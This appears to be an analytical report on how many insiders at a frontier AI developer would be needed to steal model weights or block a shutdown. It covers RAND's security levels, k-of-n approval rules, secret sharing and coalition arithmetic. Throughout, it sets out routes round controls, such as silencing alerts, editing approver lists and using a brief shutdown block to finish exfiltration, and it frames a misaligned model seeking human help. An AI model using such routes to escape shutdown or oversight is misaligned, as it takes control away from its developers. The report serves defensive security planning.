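# How few insiders at an AI developer could steal model weights or block a shutdown

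## What an insider would need in order to steal weights or stop a shutdown

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models that match or surpass the best of their time. They employ thousands of people and also give access to contractors, cloud providers and other partners. Far fewer people can copy a model out of the company, or keep it running when colleagues want to shut it down. The size of these smaller groups has always mattered for espionage. It also matters for a newer worry, that a misaligned model (one whose goals depart from what its developers intended) might get human help, and might need only a handful of people from these groups.

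### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Exfiltration means moving a usable copy outside the developer's control.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they are expensive to make and cheap to use. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids that cost and needs only two things besides the weights. One is computing power, which RAND puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The other is the model's architecture, the fixed structure of calculations that uses the weights. Many engineers know the architecture, it is small enough for one person to memorise, and a thief might be able to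 work it out from the weights.

The developer's safeguards stop working on a stolen copy. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that monitoring customers' requests is irrelevant once the model runs on someone else's machines, and that a thief can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer also can't take the copy back. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that when a company deliberately publishes a model, a hosting site can delete its copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the file keeps it. The developer is probably worse off with a stolen copy, since it may not know who has the file or even that a copy exists.

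Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, but Nevo played down the better-known case, Meta's Llama in 2023, because Meta was already giving that model to almost anyone who asked. The lack of confirmed public cases is weak evidence that theft is hard, because a competent thief would keep quiet and the victim might too.

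### What a shutdown involves

A shutdown means stopping a model from running. A model in service runs as many identical copies on many servers, so a shutdown can mean closing public access, ending internal use, halting a training run or stopping every copy, and these may require different people. A model that customers can no longer reach may still be in internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it.

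Stopping a model leaves its weights in storage unless somebody deletes them, so anyone with the right controls can start it again. Once a copy has left the company, the developer can no longer stop every copy, even if it shuts down all its own servers.

### Four things an insider may hold

An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether an employee, an executive, a contractor, or staff of a cloud provider or other partner. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that Anthropic recommends the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. An insider need not intend harm. The official US definition of insider risk, quoted in Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, covers someone who uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm.

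*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft. Insiders already have a login, so they don't have to break in as an outsider would. What they can do with that login depends on the developer's systems.

**Access to weights.** An insider can have permission to use a model without having access to its weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies and regulators, distinguishes between permission to send a model requests, permission to fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose), and access to its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models.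 They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access remained available for several weeks, but nobody took any weights.

Only someone who can read the weights can copy them, and RAND noted that most work with a model does not require flexible read access. Even a reader still has to move the file. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and a developer can set an output cap, a limit on how much data may leave the system that holds them. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Under a cap of ten gigabytes a day they take 200 days. (Both figures are own calculations, with a file size, a speed and a cap chosen for illustration.)

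People disagree about where access to weights begins. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a passage from Anthropic's 2025 safety policy that drew the line at access to "systems that process model weights". The policy classed people without such access as a basic insider risk. It classed people who had it, or could request it for a limited time, as a "sophisticated" risk, which the company's security standard was not meant to stop. Under that definition, a technician at a cloud provider might count as having access even without permission to read the weights. A count of only the people authorised to read the weights would exclude the technician and could be much smaller.

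**Deployment switches** are the controls staff use to start, stop and restart a model and to choose the servers that run it. Holding them does not give an insider a copy of the weights, because an engineer can restart a service without being able to read the file it loads. It also rarely gives an insider sole control, because colleagues on the same rota probably hold the same switches and whoever operates the data centre can cut the power.

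**Monitoring systems** record what people and models do, and raise alerts. An insider who controls them can't use them to move weights or keep a model running, but can delay the company's response. A shutdown normally starts when somebody notices a problem, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the steps a company can take after identifying a risk. An insider who silences the alert may therefore keep anyone from ordering a shutdown. Some activity also goes unnoticed without an insider's interference. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document of that name, after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters of servers.

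**Training pipelines** are the code, data and machines that produce the next model. An insider with access to them can change how a future model behaves, for example by corrupting its training data or planting a hidden trigger. The insider need not be senior. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a research programme about such triggers, cites a press account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Pipeline access does not by itself get a copy of the weights out of the company or protect a running model from shutdown. But training jobs have to read and write the weights, so a developer with loose permissions may also be giving its researchers access to them.

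### Ability and authority

An on-call engineer may have the credentials to take a model offline when only an executive has the authority to order it. The executive may have no working credentials and may not know which commands to run. An orderly shutdown then needs both people, and is held up if the executive refuses to give the order or the engineer refuses to carry it out.

An insider must be able to copy the weights to steal them, but does not need a position of authority. Authority still helps, because a senior person can request access that a junior one would not get, or pressure a subordinate to approve a transfer. This is one reason to include chief executives among the insiders, even if few of them could copy the weights without help.

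How a company enforces a rule determines whether it limits insiders' ability or only their authority. A written policy that requires two signatures won't stop someone willing to break it. If software holds a transfer until a second person approves it, only people who can change the software can get around the rule. Requiring more than one person's approval is called multi-party authorization. In May 2025 Anthropic listed a two-party version among its protections for weights, together with limits on outgoing data and formal control over changes to its systems. Without that control over changes, one administrator could switch off the other two protections.

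Some of the authority to shut down a model lies outside the company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, treats a 2026 US export-control directive as a direct example of the government's power over an AI developer. A government that orders a model offline still depends on the people who can shut it down, or on someone who can cut the power.

### Theft has to succeed once

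Suppose *n* people can each copy the weights alone, and each independently stays honest with probability *p*. The chance that at least one steals them is then 1 − *pⁿ*. Nevo worked through a case with Rodriguez and Harris in which 50 people have access and the developer is 98 percent confident in each, which makes the chance of a leak nearly two in three. Nevo also doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence. The 2 percent chance of theft per person is illustrative, and is probably much too high for an employee whom nobody has bribed, threatened or courted. The exact figure matters less than the fact that every additional person with access raises the risk, and a single theft cannot be undone.

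A block on a shutdown lasts only if every attempt to undo it fails. If colleagues make *m* independent attempts to restore the shutdown and each works with probability *q*, the block holds with probability (1 − *q*)*ᵐ*. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of working, the block survives ten attempts about 11 percent of the time (own calculation, with an invented *q*). Adding people who can shut the system down therefore makes a lasting block less likely, whereas adding people who can read the weights makes theft more likely. Treating the attempts as independent overstates the colleagues' chances, because an insider who locks them out of the controls may defeat all ten attempts at once.

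The contrast is also less sharp in practice than the formulas suggest. An output cap can stretch a theft over months, and the thief then has to go unnoticed every day, much as someone blocking a shutdown does. A block, in turn, may need to last only a few hours if that is enough time to finish an exfiltration. The developer could then regain control of its shutdown switches and still have lost control of the model. Counting the people needed for each outcome separately would miss that a brief block can be one step in a theft.

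### Knowing, deceived or passive

An insider can help steal weights or stop a shutdown by colluding knowingly, by being deceived, or by failing to act. A colluder understands what they are doing and why. A deceived insider approves or performs a harmful step without knowing what it does, for instance by signing off on a change that looks routine.

Many recruits would fall between the two. According to Nevo, intelligence services build a story around values the person already holds, and seldom ask people to betray their values outright. An employee who wants AI companies to be more open might believe that the recipient of the weights is a journalist, and one who thinks AI is moving too fast might believe that a leak will slow it down. Such a person knows that the weights are leaving but is wrong about where they are going. This still counts as knowingly helping with the exfiltration, because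 the person could refuse to take part. The deception makes people more likely to agree, but it doesn't change how many are required.

Failing to act includes a reviewer skimming a request and a colleague keeping their doubts private. The second may be common. Nevo said there is a lot of evidence that somebody near a compromised person usually suspects something, so it matters a great deal whether they report it.

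Doing nothing is more useful for blocking a shutdown than for stealing weights. A running model keeps running until a person or an automatic control stops it, so an executive whose order is required for a shutdown can block it by not answering the phone. Stealing weights requires at least one person to move them, so insiders who help only by doing nothing are not enough.

### What is public, and how to read the counts

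Outsiders can read security recommendations, company policies, risk reports, press coverage and court records, but not the lists of who holds which permission. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. RAND accepted that developers have security information they cannot responsibly share. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each tier of access, but in a confidential annex, because details of the defences could help a malicious insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company may redact from its published risk reports.

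Pressure from politicians does not always produce answers either. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered some questions, apparently including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

Each count of people therefore needs a label for its origin:

- A *recommendation* is a number that an outside body thinks developers should meet. RAND's figures for access at each of its security levels belong here, and they do not show how many people have access at any actual company.
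- A *company statement* is what a developer has published about itself. It is usually the closest thing to inside knowledge, and outsiders can seldom check it.
- A *press report* is a journalist's account, such as the one by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, of an alleged attempt at secret recording. Its reliability depends on the reporter's sources.
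- An *own calculation* is arithmetic from stated assumptions, like the 11 percent above. Change the one-in-five chance to one in ten and the block survives ten attempts about 35 percent of the time.

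## How approval rules set the smallest group that can act or block

A two-party rule like the one Anthropic listed is the simplest useful case of a k-of-n rule, which allows an action once any *k* of *n* named people approve it. In game theory, a group large enough to make the action happen is a winning coalition, and a group large enough to prevent it is a blocking coalition. Any *k* approvers can win. Blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 people, which leaves fewer than *k* to approve. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so each extra approval required to act reduces the number of people needed to block by one.

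With five approvers, the arithmetic (own calculation) gives:

| Rule | Smallest group that can copy the weights or order a shutdown | Smallest group that can prevent a copy or block a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

Stealing the weights takes a winning coalition, while preventing a shutdown takes a blocking one. If a developer uses the same five people and a 2-of-5 rule for both decisions, two insiders can release a copy of the weights, but it takes four to prevent a shutdown. Under 5-of-5, a theft takes all five, but any one of them can prevent a shutdown by refusing to sign. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir warned that when a group needs everyone's consent, each member's veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". Under 3-of-5, either act takes three insiders, and no single rule for five people can require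 more than three for both.

An absent approver has the same effect as one who refuses. If a shutdown needs approval from three of five people and two are on leave, any one of the remaining three can block it.

A developer can set different rules for copying the weights and shutting down the model. If it required all five approvals for a copy but only one for a shutdown, stealing the weights and blocking a shutdown would each take five people. The drawback is that one nervous or malicious approver could take a commercial service offline. If any one approver can also restart the model, a single insider can undo every shutdown, but if restarting takes all five, a single insider can keep the model off indefinitely. The second problem is probably less harmful when the worry is a misaligned model, though a company losing revenue by the hour may disagree.

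### The smallest group over all routes

These counts hold only if nobody can get around the approvers. When there are several routes to the same result, the smallest winning coalition is the smallest group that can complete any one of them. If one route takes five people, another takes two and a third takes one, then one person is enough. RAND similarly argued that different kinds of attack on weights often work as independent paths, and that extra protection on one doesn't make up for a gap on another. Its example was a well-secured system with a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere.

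A company might let any two of its eight approvers release a copy of the model weights, but let one administrator edit the list of approvers alone. That administrator could add accounts they control or lower the required number of approvals to one. The smallest group that can release a copy is therefore one person, who may not be among the eight approvers. The company can bring the minimum back to two by requiring two people to approve either change, as long as nobody can switch off that requirement alone.

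Emergency powers need the same scrutiny. An on-call engineer who may act alone and explain afterwards is a winning coalition of one, even if they have never misused the power. A manager who can grant themselves access without a second person's approval is also a winning coalition of one.

RAND addresses these routes by recommending that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, and that developers prevent anyone from bypassing this rule by forcing a submission, opening the files directly or exploiting an existing flaw. For the highest of its five security levels, RAND also rules out any system for recovering a lost key or escalating a request for access. This closes the emergency route, but it means that data can't be recovered if its key is lost.

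Extra routes to a shutdown, by contrast, make it harder to block, because anyone trying to block it has to close all of them. Say a committee can order a shutdown by a 3-of-5 vote, and any one of four on-call engineers can also carry one out without asking. If no engineer sits on the committee, blocking the shutdown takes seven people: three committee members and all four engineers. If two of the engineers are also committee members, it takes five: the four engineers and one other member. (Both figures are this report's own calculations.) But an administrator who can revoke everyone's permissions at once may be able to block the shutdown alone. Control over permissions can therefore help someone steal weights or block a shutdown, and a count of only the named approvers leaves out the people who have that control.

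### Enforcing the threshold with mathematics

Threshold secret sharing, which Shamir introduced, fixes the number of people required without relying on a setting that an administrator can change. It splits a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* can reconstruct it and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. Shamir began from an older puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this would take 462 locks, and each scientist would need 252 keys.

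Shamir's method replaces the locks with a curve. For a rule that needs two people, the curve is a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point on the line. Two points fix a line, so any two people can work out where it crosses. One point fits a line through every possible secret, so one person alone learns nothing. In general the method uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1,

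*q*(*x*) = *D* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹,

where *D* is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and person *i* receives *q*(*i*). All the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, meaning that only remainders after division by that prime count.

In a small example (own calculation), the secret is 7, the random slope is 3 and the prime is 11. The first person gets 7 + 3 = 10. The second gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. Together they find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, and subtract it from 10 to recover 7. The first person alone knows only that the line passes through the point (1, 10), and each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one such line.

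Weights are too large to split conveniently this way, so a developer would encrypt them with an ordinary key and split the key. Shamir recommended *n* = 2*k* − 1 for storing keys, which for *k* = 3 gives the 3-of-5 rule. The owner can then recover the key after losing two pieces, and a thief who gets two pieces learns nothing about it.

However, the threshold is a number of pieces, and one person may hold several. Shamir described a company in which ordinary executives hold one piece each, vice-presidents two and the president three. Signing a check takes three pieces, so three executives can do it together or the president can do it alone. A dishonest president therefore needs no accomplices, whereas a dishonest executive would need two if everyone held one piece.

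A larger weakness appears when somebody uses the key. Shamir's check-signing machine assembles a temporary copy of the whole key and destroys it afterwards. Servers running an AI model can't do the same with the weights, because they need usable weights for as long as they are answering requests. Anyone who can read a server's memory, or change the program that loads the weights, can copy them without holding any piece of the key. The effective threshold then depends on the rule that protects the servers. The key is also exposed at the start, because the person or machine that generated it had all of it before splitting it.

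RAND's main proposal for protecting weights in use was confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights inside a sealed area that runs only audited, signed code and lets out only the model's answers. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a strategic next step. In mid-2024, however, RAND did not yet consider it ready for production, and the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Even a mature version would require trusting the people who audit and sign the code, because they would decide what could leave the sealed area.

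Secret sharing is also of limited use for a shutdown because it can't stop a model that is already running with decrypted weights. If every restart needs the key and no decrypted copy survives elsewhere, *n* − *k* + 1 holders can help keep a stopped model off by withholding their pieces.

### Which insider tips the balance

Some members of a group matter more than others, even when the group's minimum size is fixed. A pivotal insider is someone whose cooperation turns a group that cannot succeed into one that can. In 1954, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure members' influence. Their method considers every order in which participants could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, exactly one person's arrival gives the coalition enough support to win. A participant's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all orders in which that participant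 is pivotal.

RAND recommended that every authorised copy of the full weights need approval from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. A minimal version has one executive, E, and two engineers, A and B, and needs E's approval plus at least one engineer's. Three people can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Pivotal person |
|---|---|
| E, A, B | A |
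| E, B, A | B |
| A, E, B | E |
| B, E, A | E |
| A, B, E | E |
| B, A, E | E |

The executive is pivotal in four of the six orders and has an index of 2/3, while each engineer has 1/6. Under a plain 2-of-3 rule, each person would have 1/3. Both rules require two people to release a copy, but with the veto, the two engineers can't release one without the executive, and the executive can block a release alone.

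If we add an administrator who can make a copy alone, the administrator is pivotal in 14 of the 24 possible orders, the executive in six and each engineer in two (own calculation). The administrator's index is 58 percent, and the executive's falls from 67 percent to 25 percent although the approval rule has not changed.

The index treats every order of recruitment as equally likely, but a recruiter can choose whom to approach first, and who is useful next depends on who has already agreed. If engineer A has agreed and no administrator is available, the only useful next recruit is the executive; engineer B adds nothing. Under a 2-of-5 rule with one approver already recruited, any of the other four can complete the pair, so if one refuses, the recruiter can still try three. The index is most useful for finding roles whose power is not visible on the organisation chart.

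### Why a small coalition is cheaper to reward

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory, which describes what it takes to hold such a group together. In their account, a leader stays in power by keeping a winning coalition satisfied, and draws its members from a larger pool of people who could belong to it, the selectorate. The leader can offer private rewards, which only coalition members receive, or public goods, which benefit everybody.

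A leader who buys loyalty with private rewards must divide them among the whole coalition. A budget of $30 million gives three people $10 million each, or a hundred people $300,000 each (our own illustrative calculation). Leaders with small coalitions therefore tend to use private rewards, while leaders who depend on large ones find it more efficient to provide public goods. Similarly, if two people at an AI developer can release the weights, a recruiter can offer each of them a large reward.

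The number of eligible approvers also affects how much each one can demand. In selectorate theory, coalition members settle for less when the leader could easily replace them. If any two of fifty approvers are enough, an approver who asks for too much can expect the recruiter to try someone else. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the recruiter needs all five, so each could hold out for most of what the weights are worth. A long list of approvers with a low threshold is the worst combination for the developer, because the recruiter needs few people and has many to choose from.

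The comparison with politics has limits. A ruler's supporters usually receive their rewards openly and over many years, whereas an insider who takes a bribe risks prison and has no way to enforce the bargain. The benefits also need not go only to the participants. An employee who thinks a leak would benefit the public may want no money, and the same argument might persuade three people or three hundred at little extra cost. A small coalition still has an advantage, because each additional person approached might report the plan.

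### The chance that a list already contains enough people

A recruiter may not be starting from nothing, because some approvers may already be compromised. Suppose each person on a list of *n* is compromised with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of them are is

1 − Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. With *p* at 1 percent, the results (own calculation) are:

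| Compromised people | List of 20 | List of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | 63% |
| At least two | 1.7% | 26% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 7.9% |

Like Nevo's 2 percent, the 1 percent is illustrative. On a list of 20, moving from a one-person to a two-person rule cuts the risk about elevenfold. On a list of 100, it cuts the risk by little more than half. On these assumptions, a developer that moved from a one-person rule with 20 people to a two-person rule with 100 would face a higher risk than before.

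Limiting how many people can access model weights takes deliberate effort. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, many people have access to a large model's weights because so many teams work on it. The paper's first line of defence is "least privilege", which gives access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. A dedicated team would also monitor how people use their access and look for chances to reduce it.

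Nuclear security experts have had a related dispute over whether more guards make a site safer. After the September 2001 attacks, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that additional guards could increase the danger they were meant to reduce, partly because each new guard might be an insider. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear sector. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed about the risk but pointed out that a very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Bunn noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. This suggests that an AI developer's list of approvers should be long enough to meet the chosen threshold when some are on leave or ill, and not much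 longer.

Bunn and Sagan also disagreed about shirking, the tendency to take less care when others share the job. In Sagan's model, a guard working alone is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six achieves nothing. Bunn instead had each added guard reduce everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, and found that the force's overall effectiveness rose much higher and never collapsed. Neither had public data to settle the matter. Approvers could also shirk, each assuming that another has read the request, and a fifth signature would then add less protection than the formula implies.

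The assumption of independence is harder to defend than the 1 percent. *AI Security Priorities* reports that states are seeking access to US AI technology through insider recruitment and deceptive applications for remote jobs. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one approver and needs two will try to recruit the second, probably with the first one's help. Two people whom rival services had compromised separately might never learn about each other, and would still count in the table even though they weren't working together.

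Suppose, with invented figures, that in one year out of ten a foreign service targets a list of 20 people and compromises each with a probability of 10 percent, and that nobody is compromised in the other nine years. The average rate is still 1 percent per person per year, but the cases now fall in the same years. Compared with independent cases, the chance of at least one compromised person in a given year falls from 18 percent to 8.8 percent, while the chance of at least two rises from 1.7 percent to 6.1 percent, and of at least three from 0.1 percent to 3.2 percent. With independent cases, a three-person rule looked about 180 times as safe as letting anyone on the list act alone. With the campaign, it is less than three times as safe. A single false report that misleads several approvers at once would weaken the rule in the same way.

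## How many people could reach the weights under RAND's security levels

The more people who have access to a model's weights, the more likely it is that enough of them would take part in a theft. RAND's 2024 report still has the most detailed published advice on how many people should have access, and later work on AI security has built on its scale of security levels instead of replacing it.

### Insiders first appear at the third level

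RAND based its benchmark largely on interviews with experts, 32 according to the methodology chapter and 31 according to the conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six national security officials, six people from the information security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and only two specialists in insider threats.

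With these experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in, and estimated how well each would work for five grades of attacker. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection needed against one grade. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who may reach the weights |
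|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Relevant employees, including the whole development team |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | As SL3, but no person or pair can enter the protected area without a further check |
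| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | As SL4, but nobody works with the system alone |

SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Researchers at an SL2 company may copy the weights to other servers without a central record, as long as each copy meets the rules on encryption and logging. One insider could therefore be enough to steal the weights, and that insider could be anyone on the development team.

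SL3 groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. It is meant for insiders such as disgruntled employees. An insider who works for a foreign intelligence service can draw on far more help, and stopping that service requires SL4 or SL5.

The experts thought recruitment would often work at an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They estimated that a single attempt to bribe or persuade an employee would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of advancing a theft for the most capable attackers in the crime-syndicate grade, and over 80 percent for the top states. For getting an agent hired, they estimated at most 20 percent for the syndicates and over 80 percent for the top states. These figures are rounded judgements, and the experts disagreed more about human intelligence operations than about ordinary hacking.

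### The ceilings of 100, 50 and 20

RAND sets a separate SL3 ceiling for each of three kinds of access:

- 100 people may run any code they like on a system that holds the weights, with a cap on how much data can leave it.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies of the weights.

The same person can be on more than one list. In total, 100 people have access if everybody with a stronger permission also has the weaker ones, and 170 if the lists don't overlap (own calculation). The ceilings exclude customers and employees who only send requests to the model, as well as researchers who fine-tune it through a narrow interface that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. A developer could therefore have several hundred people improving a model and still meet the SL3 ceilings.

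Permission to access the weights expires unless someone renews it. No outside service may have access. But SL3 lets a developer store the weights with a cloud provider, on machines that no other customer uses, so the provider's technicians might work beside servers whose data they have no permission to read.

The security team can be larger than the group of people who use the weights. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger, which makes 150 people at a company of 3,000 (own calculation). Most of them would never need access to the weights, but some would review requests, run the monitoring or administer permissions, and RAND does not limit how many people do this work. It also does not limit how many people may stop or restart a model, because its levels deal only with theft.

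To meet the ceilings on how many people can reach the weights, a developer would have to change how its researchers work as well as remove people's access. RAND noted that popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) gives its users full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids outside an isolated network. Researchers would have to rebuild those tools or move their work onto the isolated network.

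### The smallest group that would have to know

SL3 combines the ceilings with the approval rules already described. Two people must approve sensitive code, including the code through which staff use the weights, and several people, including a key executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. Security staff must also review any sensitive action before it takes effect.

RAND doesn't specify whether the author of a code change or the security reviewer can be one of its two approvers. If both can, two people who know what the change does can get it through. If only the author can, it takes three people, and if neither can, it takes four (own calculation). The most natural reading probably requires three: an author, a colleague and someone from security.

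An official copy also takes between two and four people. "Several" approvers means at least two. If one is an executive who, as chief information security officer, also carries out the security review, and the other is one of the 20 people who can make copies, those two can do it alone. If different people approve, review and copy, it takes four: two approvers, a reviewer and someone to make the copy. The executive is the hardest to replace, because someone recruiting insiders has up to 20 candidates to make the copy but possibly only one for the executive's role.

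This copy would still be inside the company, because SL3 allows only a fixed number of copies and keeps them all under the same access controls. To steal the weights, the group would also have to get the file out, which might take another accomplice.

The isolated network has the weakest rule. The 50 people allowed to use it can run any code and produce unlimited output. The protection comes from cutting all outside connections and keeping electronic devices from entering or leaving the room. SL3 doesn't require a second person to be present, so someone who got a device past the check could take the weights without anyone's approval. If they needed help from whoever runs the check, the theft would take two people. RAND expected that keeping digital devices out might become harder over time.

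So if the device check works, a theft under SL3 would need at least two people who know about it if the company reads the approval rules loosely, or three or four if it reads them strictly. Fewer people need to know if some approvers sign requests without understanding them.

### How many people an output cap requires

The 100 people with capped access can't simply copy the file out. RAND's example gives each approved researcher one gigabyte (GB) of output a month to use freely, and allows at most 50 such accounts. If *S* is the amount of data a thief needs, *q* the monthly quota and *T* the number of months available, the number of accounts required is

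*S* / (*q* × *T*), rounded up.

Stealing a one-terabyte (1,000 GB) model would take one account 1,000 months and 50 accounts 20 months. Research on compressing models suggests that a thief may not need the whole file, and RAND advised developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, the theft would take one account 100 months, nine accounts just over 11 months, and 50 accounts two months.

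| Time available | Accounts needed for 1,000 GB | Accounts needed for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 84 | 9 |
| Two years | 42 | 5 |
| Five years | 17 | 2 |

These figures are my own calculations. The 84 accounts exceed the example's limit of 50, so a full copy within a year is impossible. Waiting five years reduces the group to two, but a model that old would probably be worth little to a thief.

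The one-terabyte figure dates from 2024, when RAND estimated that some frontier models were at least that large and expected them to grow. Developers of closed models seldom publish current sizes. If the quota stays the same, the number of accounts needed rises in proportion to model size. For a five-terabyte model with a useful size one tenth of that, stealing the weights within a year takes 42 accounts instead of nine (own calculation). RAND also warned that output caps may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need the same protection.

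Recruiting more people speeds up the theft only if each account has its own quota. RAND also described a server that can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour in total. At that rate, about 3.5 GB a year, stealing even 100 GB would take more than 28 years, however many people took part (own calculation).

RAND suggested limiting this kind of access to under 1 percent of the weights per year overall, or under 10 GB for a one-terabyte model. The monthly quota allows far more. A single researcher who used all of it every month would take out 12 GB a year, and fifty accounts could together take out 600 GB, or 60 percent of the model (own calculations). To stay under 1 percent, a developer would have to enforce the limit across all accounts together.

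An attacker who controls nine employees' accounts can also use nine quotas without any of those employees cooperating. RAND intended its SL3 measures to work against outsiders posing as employees as well as real insiders. These measures include automated monitoring for unusual amounts of outgoing data. The monitoring should flag nine accounts that use up their quotas every month for most of a year, unless many honest researchers do the same.

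The experts argued heatedly about caps on how much data can be taken out. Some considered them extremely useful for preventing theft and thought they would hinder legitimate work very little. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The arithmetic supports the view that caps are effective, provided that nobody can quietly raise the limit. It doesn't show how much they would hinder legitimate work, which depends on how much data researchers need to take out.

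### Should the list be in the low tens?

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless developers cut this number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND reported both positions but little of the reasoning behind them.

The main reason to keep the access list short is that fewer people means a lower chance that any of them is compromised. At the illustrative 1 percent rate used earlier, cutting the list from 100 people to 12 lowers that chance from 63 percent to 11 percent (own calculation). A short list is also easier to vet and watch. SL3 calls for extensive screening of everyone with access every six months, or 200 screenings a year for 100 people and 24 for 12.

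Training, fine-tuning and some interpretability research all need the weights, so a company that restricts access to them too tightly may fall behind its competitors. Thiergart (2025) similarly argued in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that compartmentalising information to the extreme degree typical of US insider-threat programmes would reduce productivity too much for AI companies, which have to keep innovating at a competitive pace.

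RAND's ceiling of 20 people who can make copies is roughly in the low tens, but its ceiling of 100 people with capped access is not. RAND argued that restricting what people can do with the weights makes the trade-off between security and productivity much less severe, and the numbers support this. If any one of the 100 people could take a copy alone, the relevant risk would be the 63 percent chance that at least one of them is compromised. If a theft takes nine of them, the chance that the list already contains nine compromised people is about one in a million (own calculation).

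The second figure understates the risk because it again assumes independence, and someone who can raise the cap doesn't need eight accomplices. Still, it suggests that the experts who wanted access limited to the low tens of people were right about those who can copy the weights by themselves or change the controls, but less clearly right about everyone else.

### What the two highest levels add

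RAND's SL4 and SL5 keep the limits of 100, 50 and 20 but make it harder for the people on the lists to act alone.

At SL4, guards and digital systems monitor every route to the machines that hold the weights, so that no single person or pair can get in without further approval or validation. Physical access therefore takes at least three people, or two who can defeat an automatic check. Hardware also replaces software in enforcing the output cap, for example through cables with limited data capacity. An administrator can no longer remove the cap by changing a setting, and anyone who wants to change the cable has to get past the guards.

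SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code around the weights and putting it into effect. RAND's concern was an attacker who controls several employees' devices and uses them to propose and approve a change overnight. The delay gives colleagues outside the group time to object, though it doesn't raise the number of approvals. It helps only if some of those colleagues look at the change. If five of them do and each has a one-in-four chance of spotting the problem, the change gets through about 24 percent of the time (own calculation, with invented figures).

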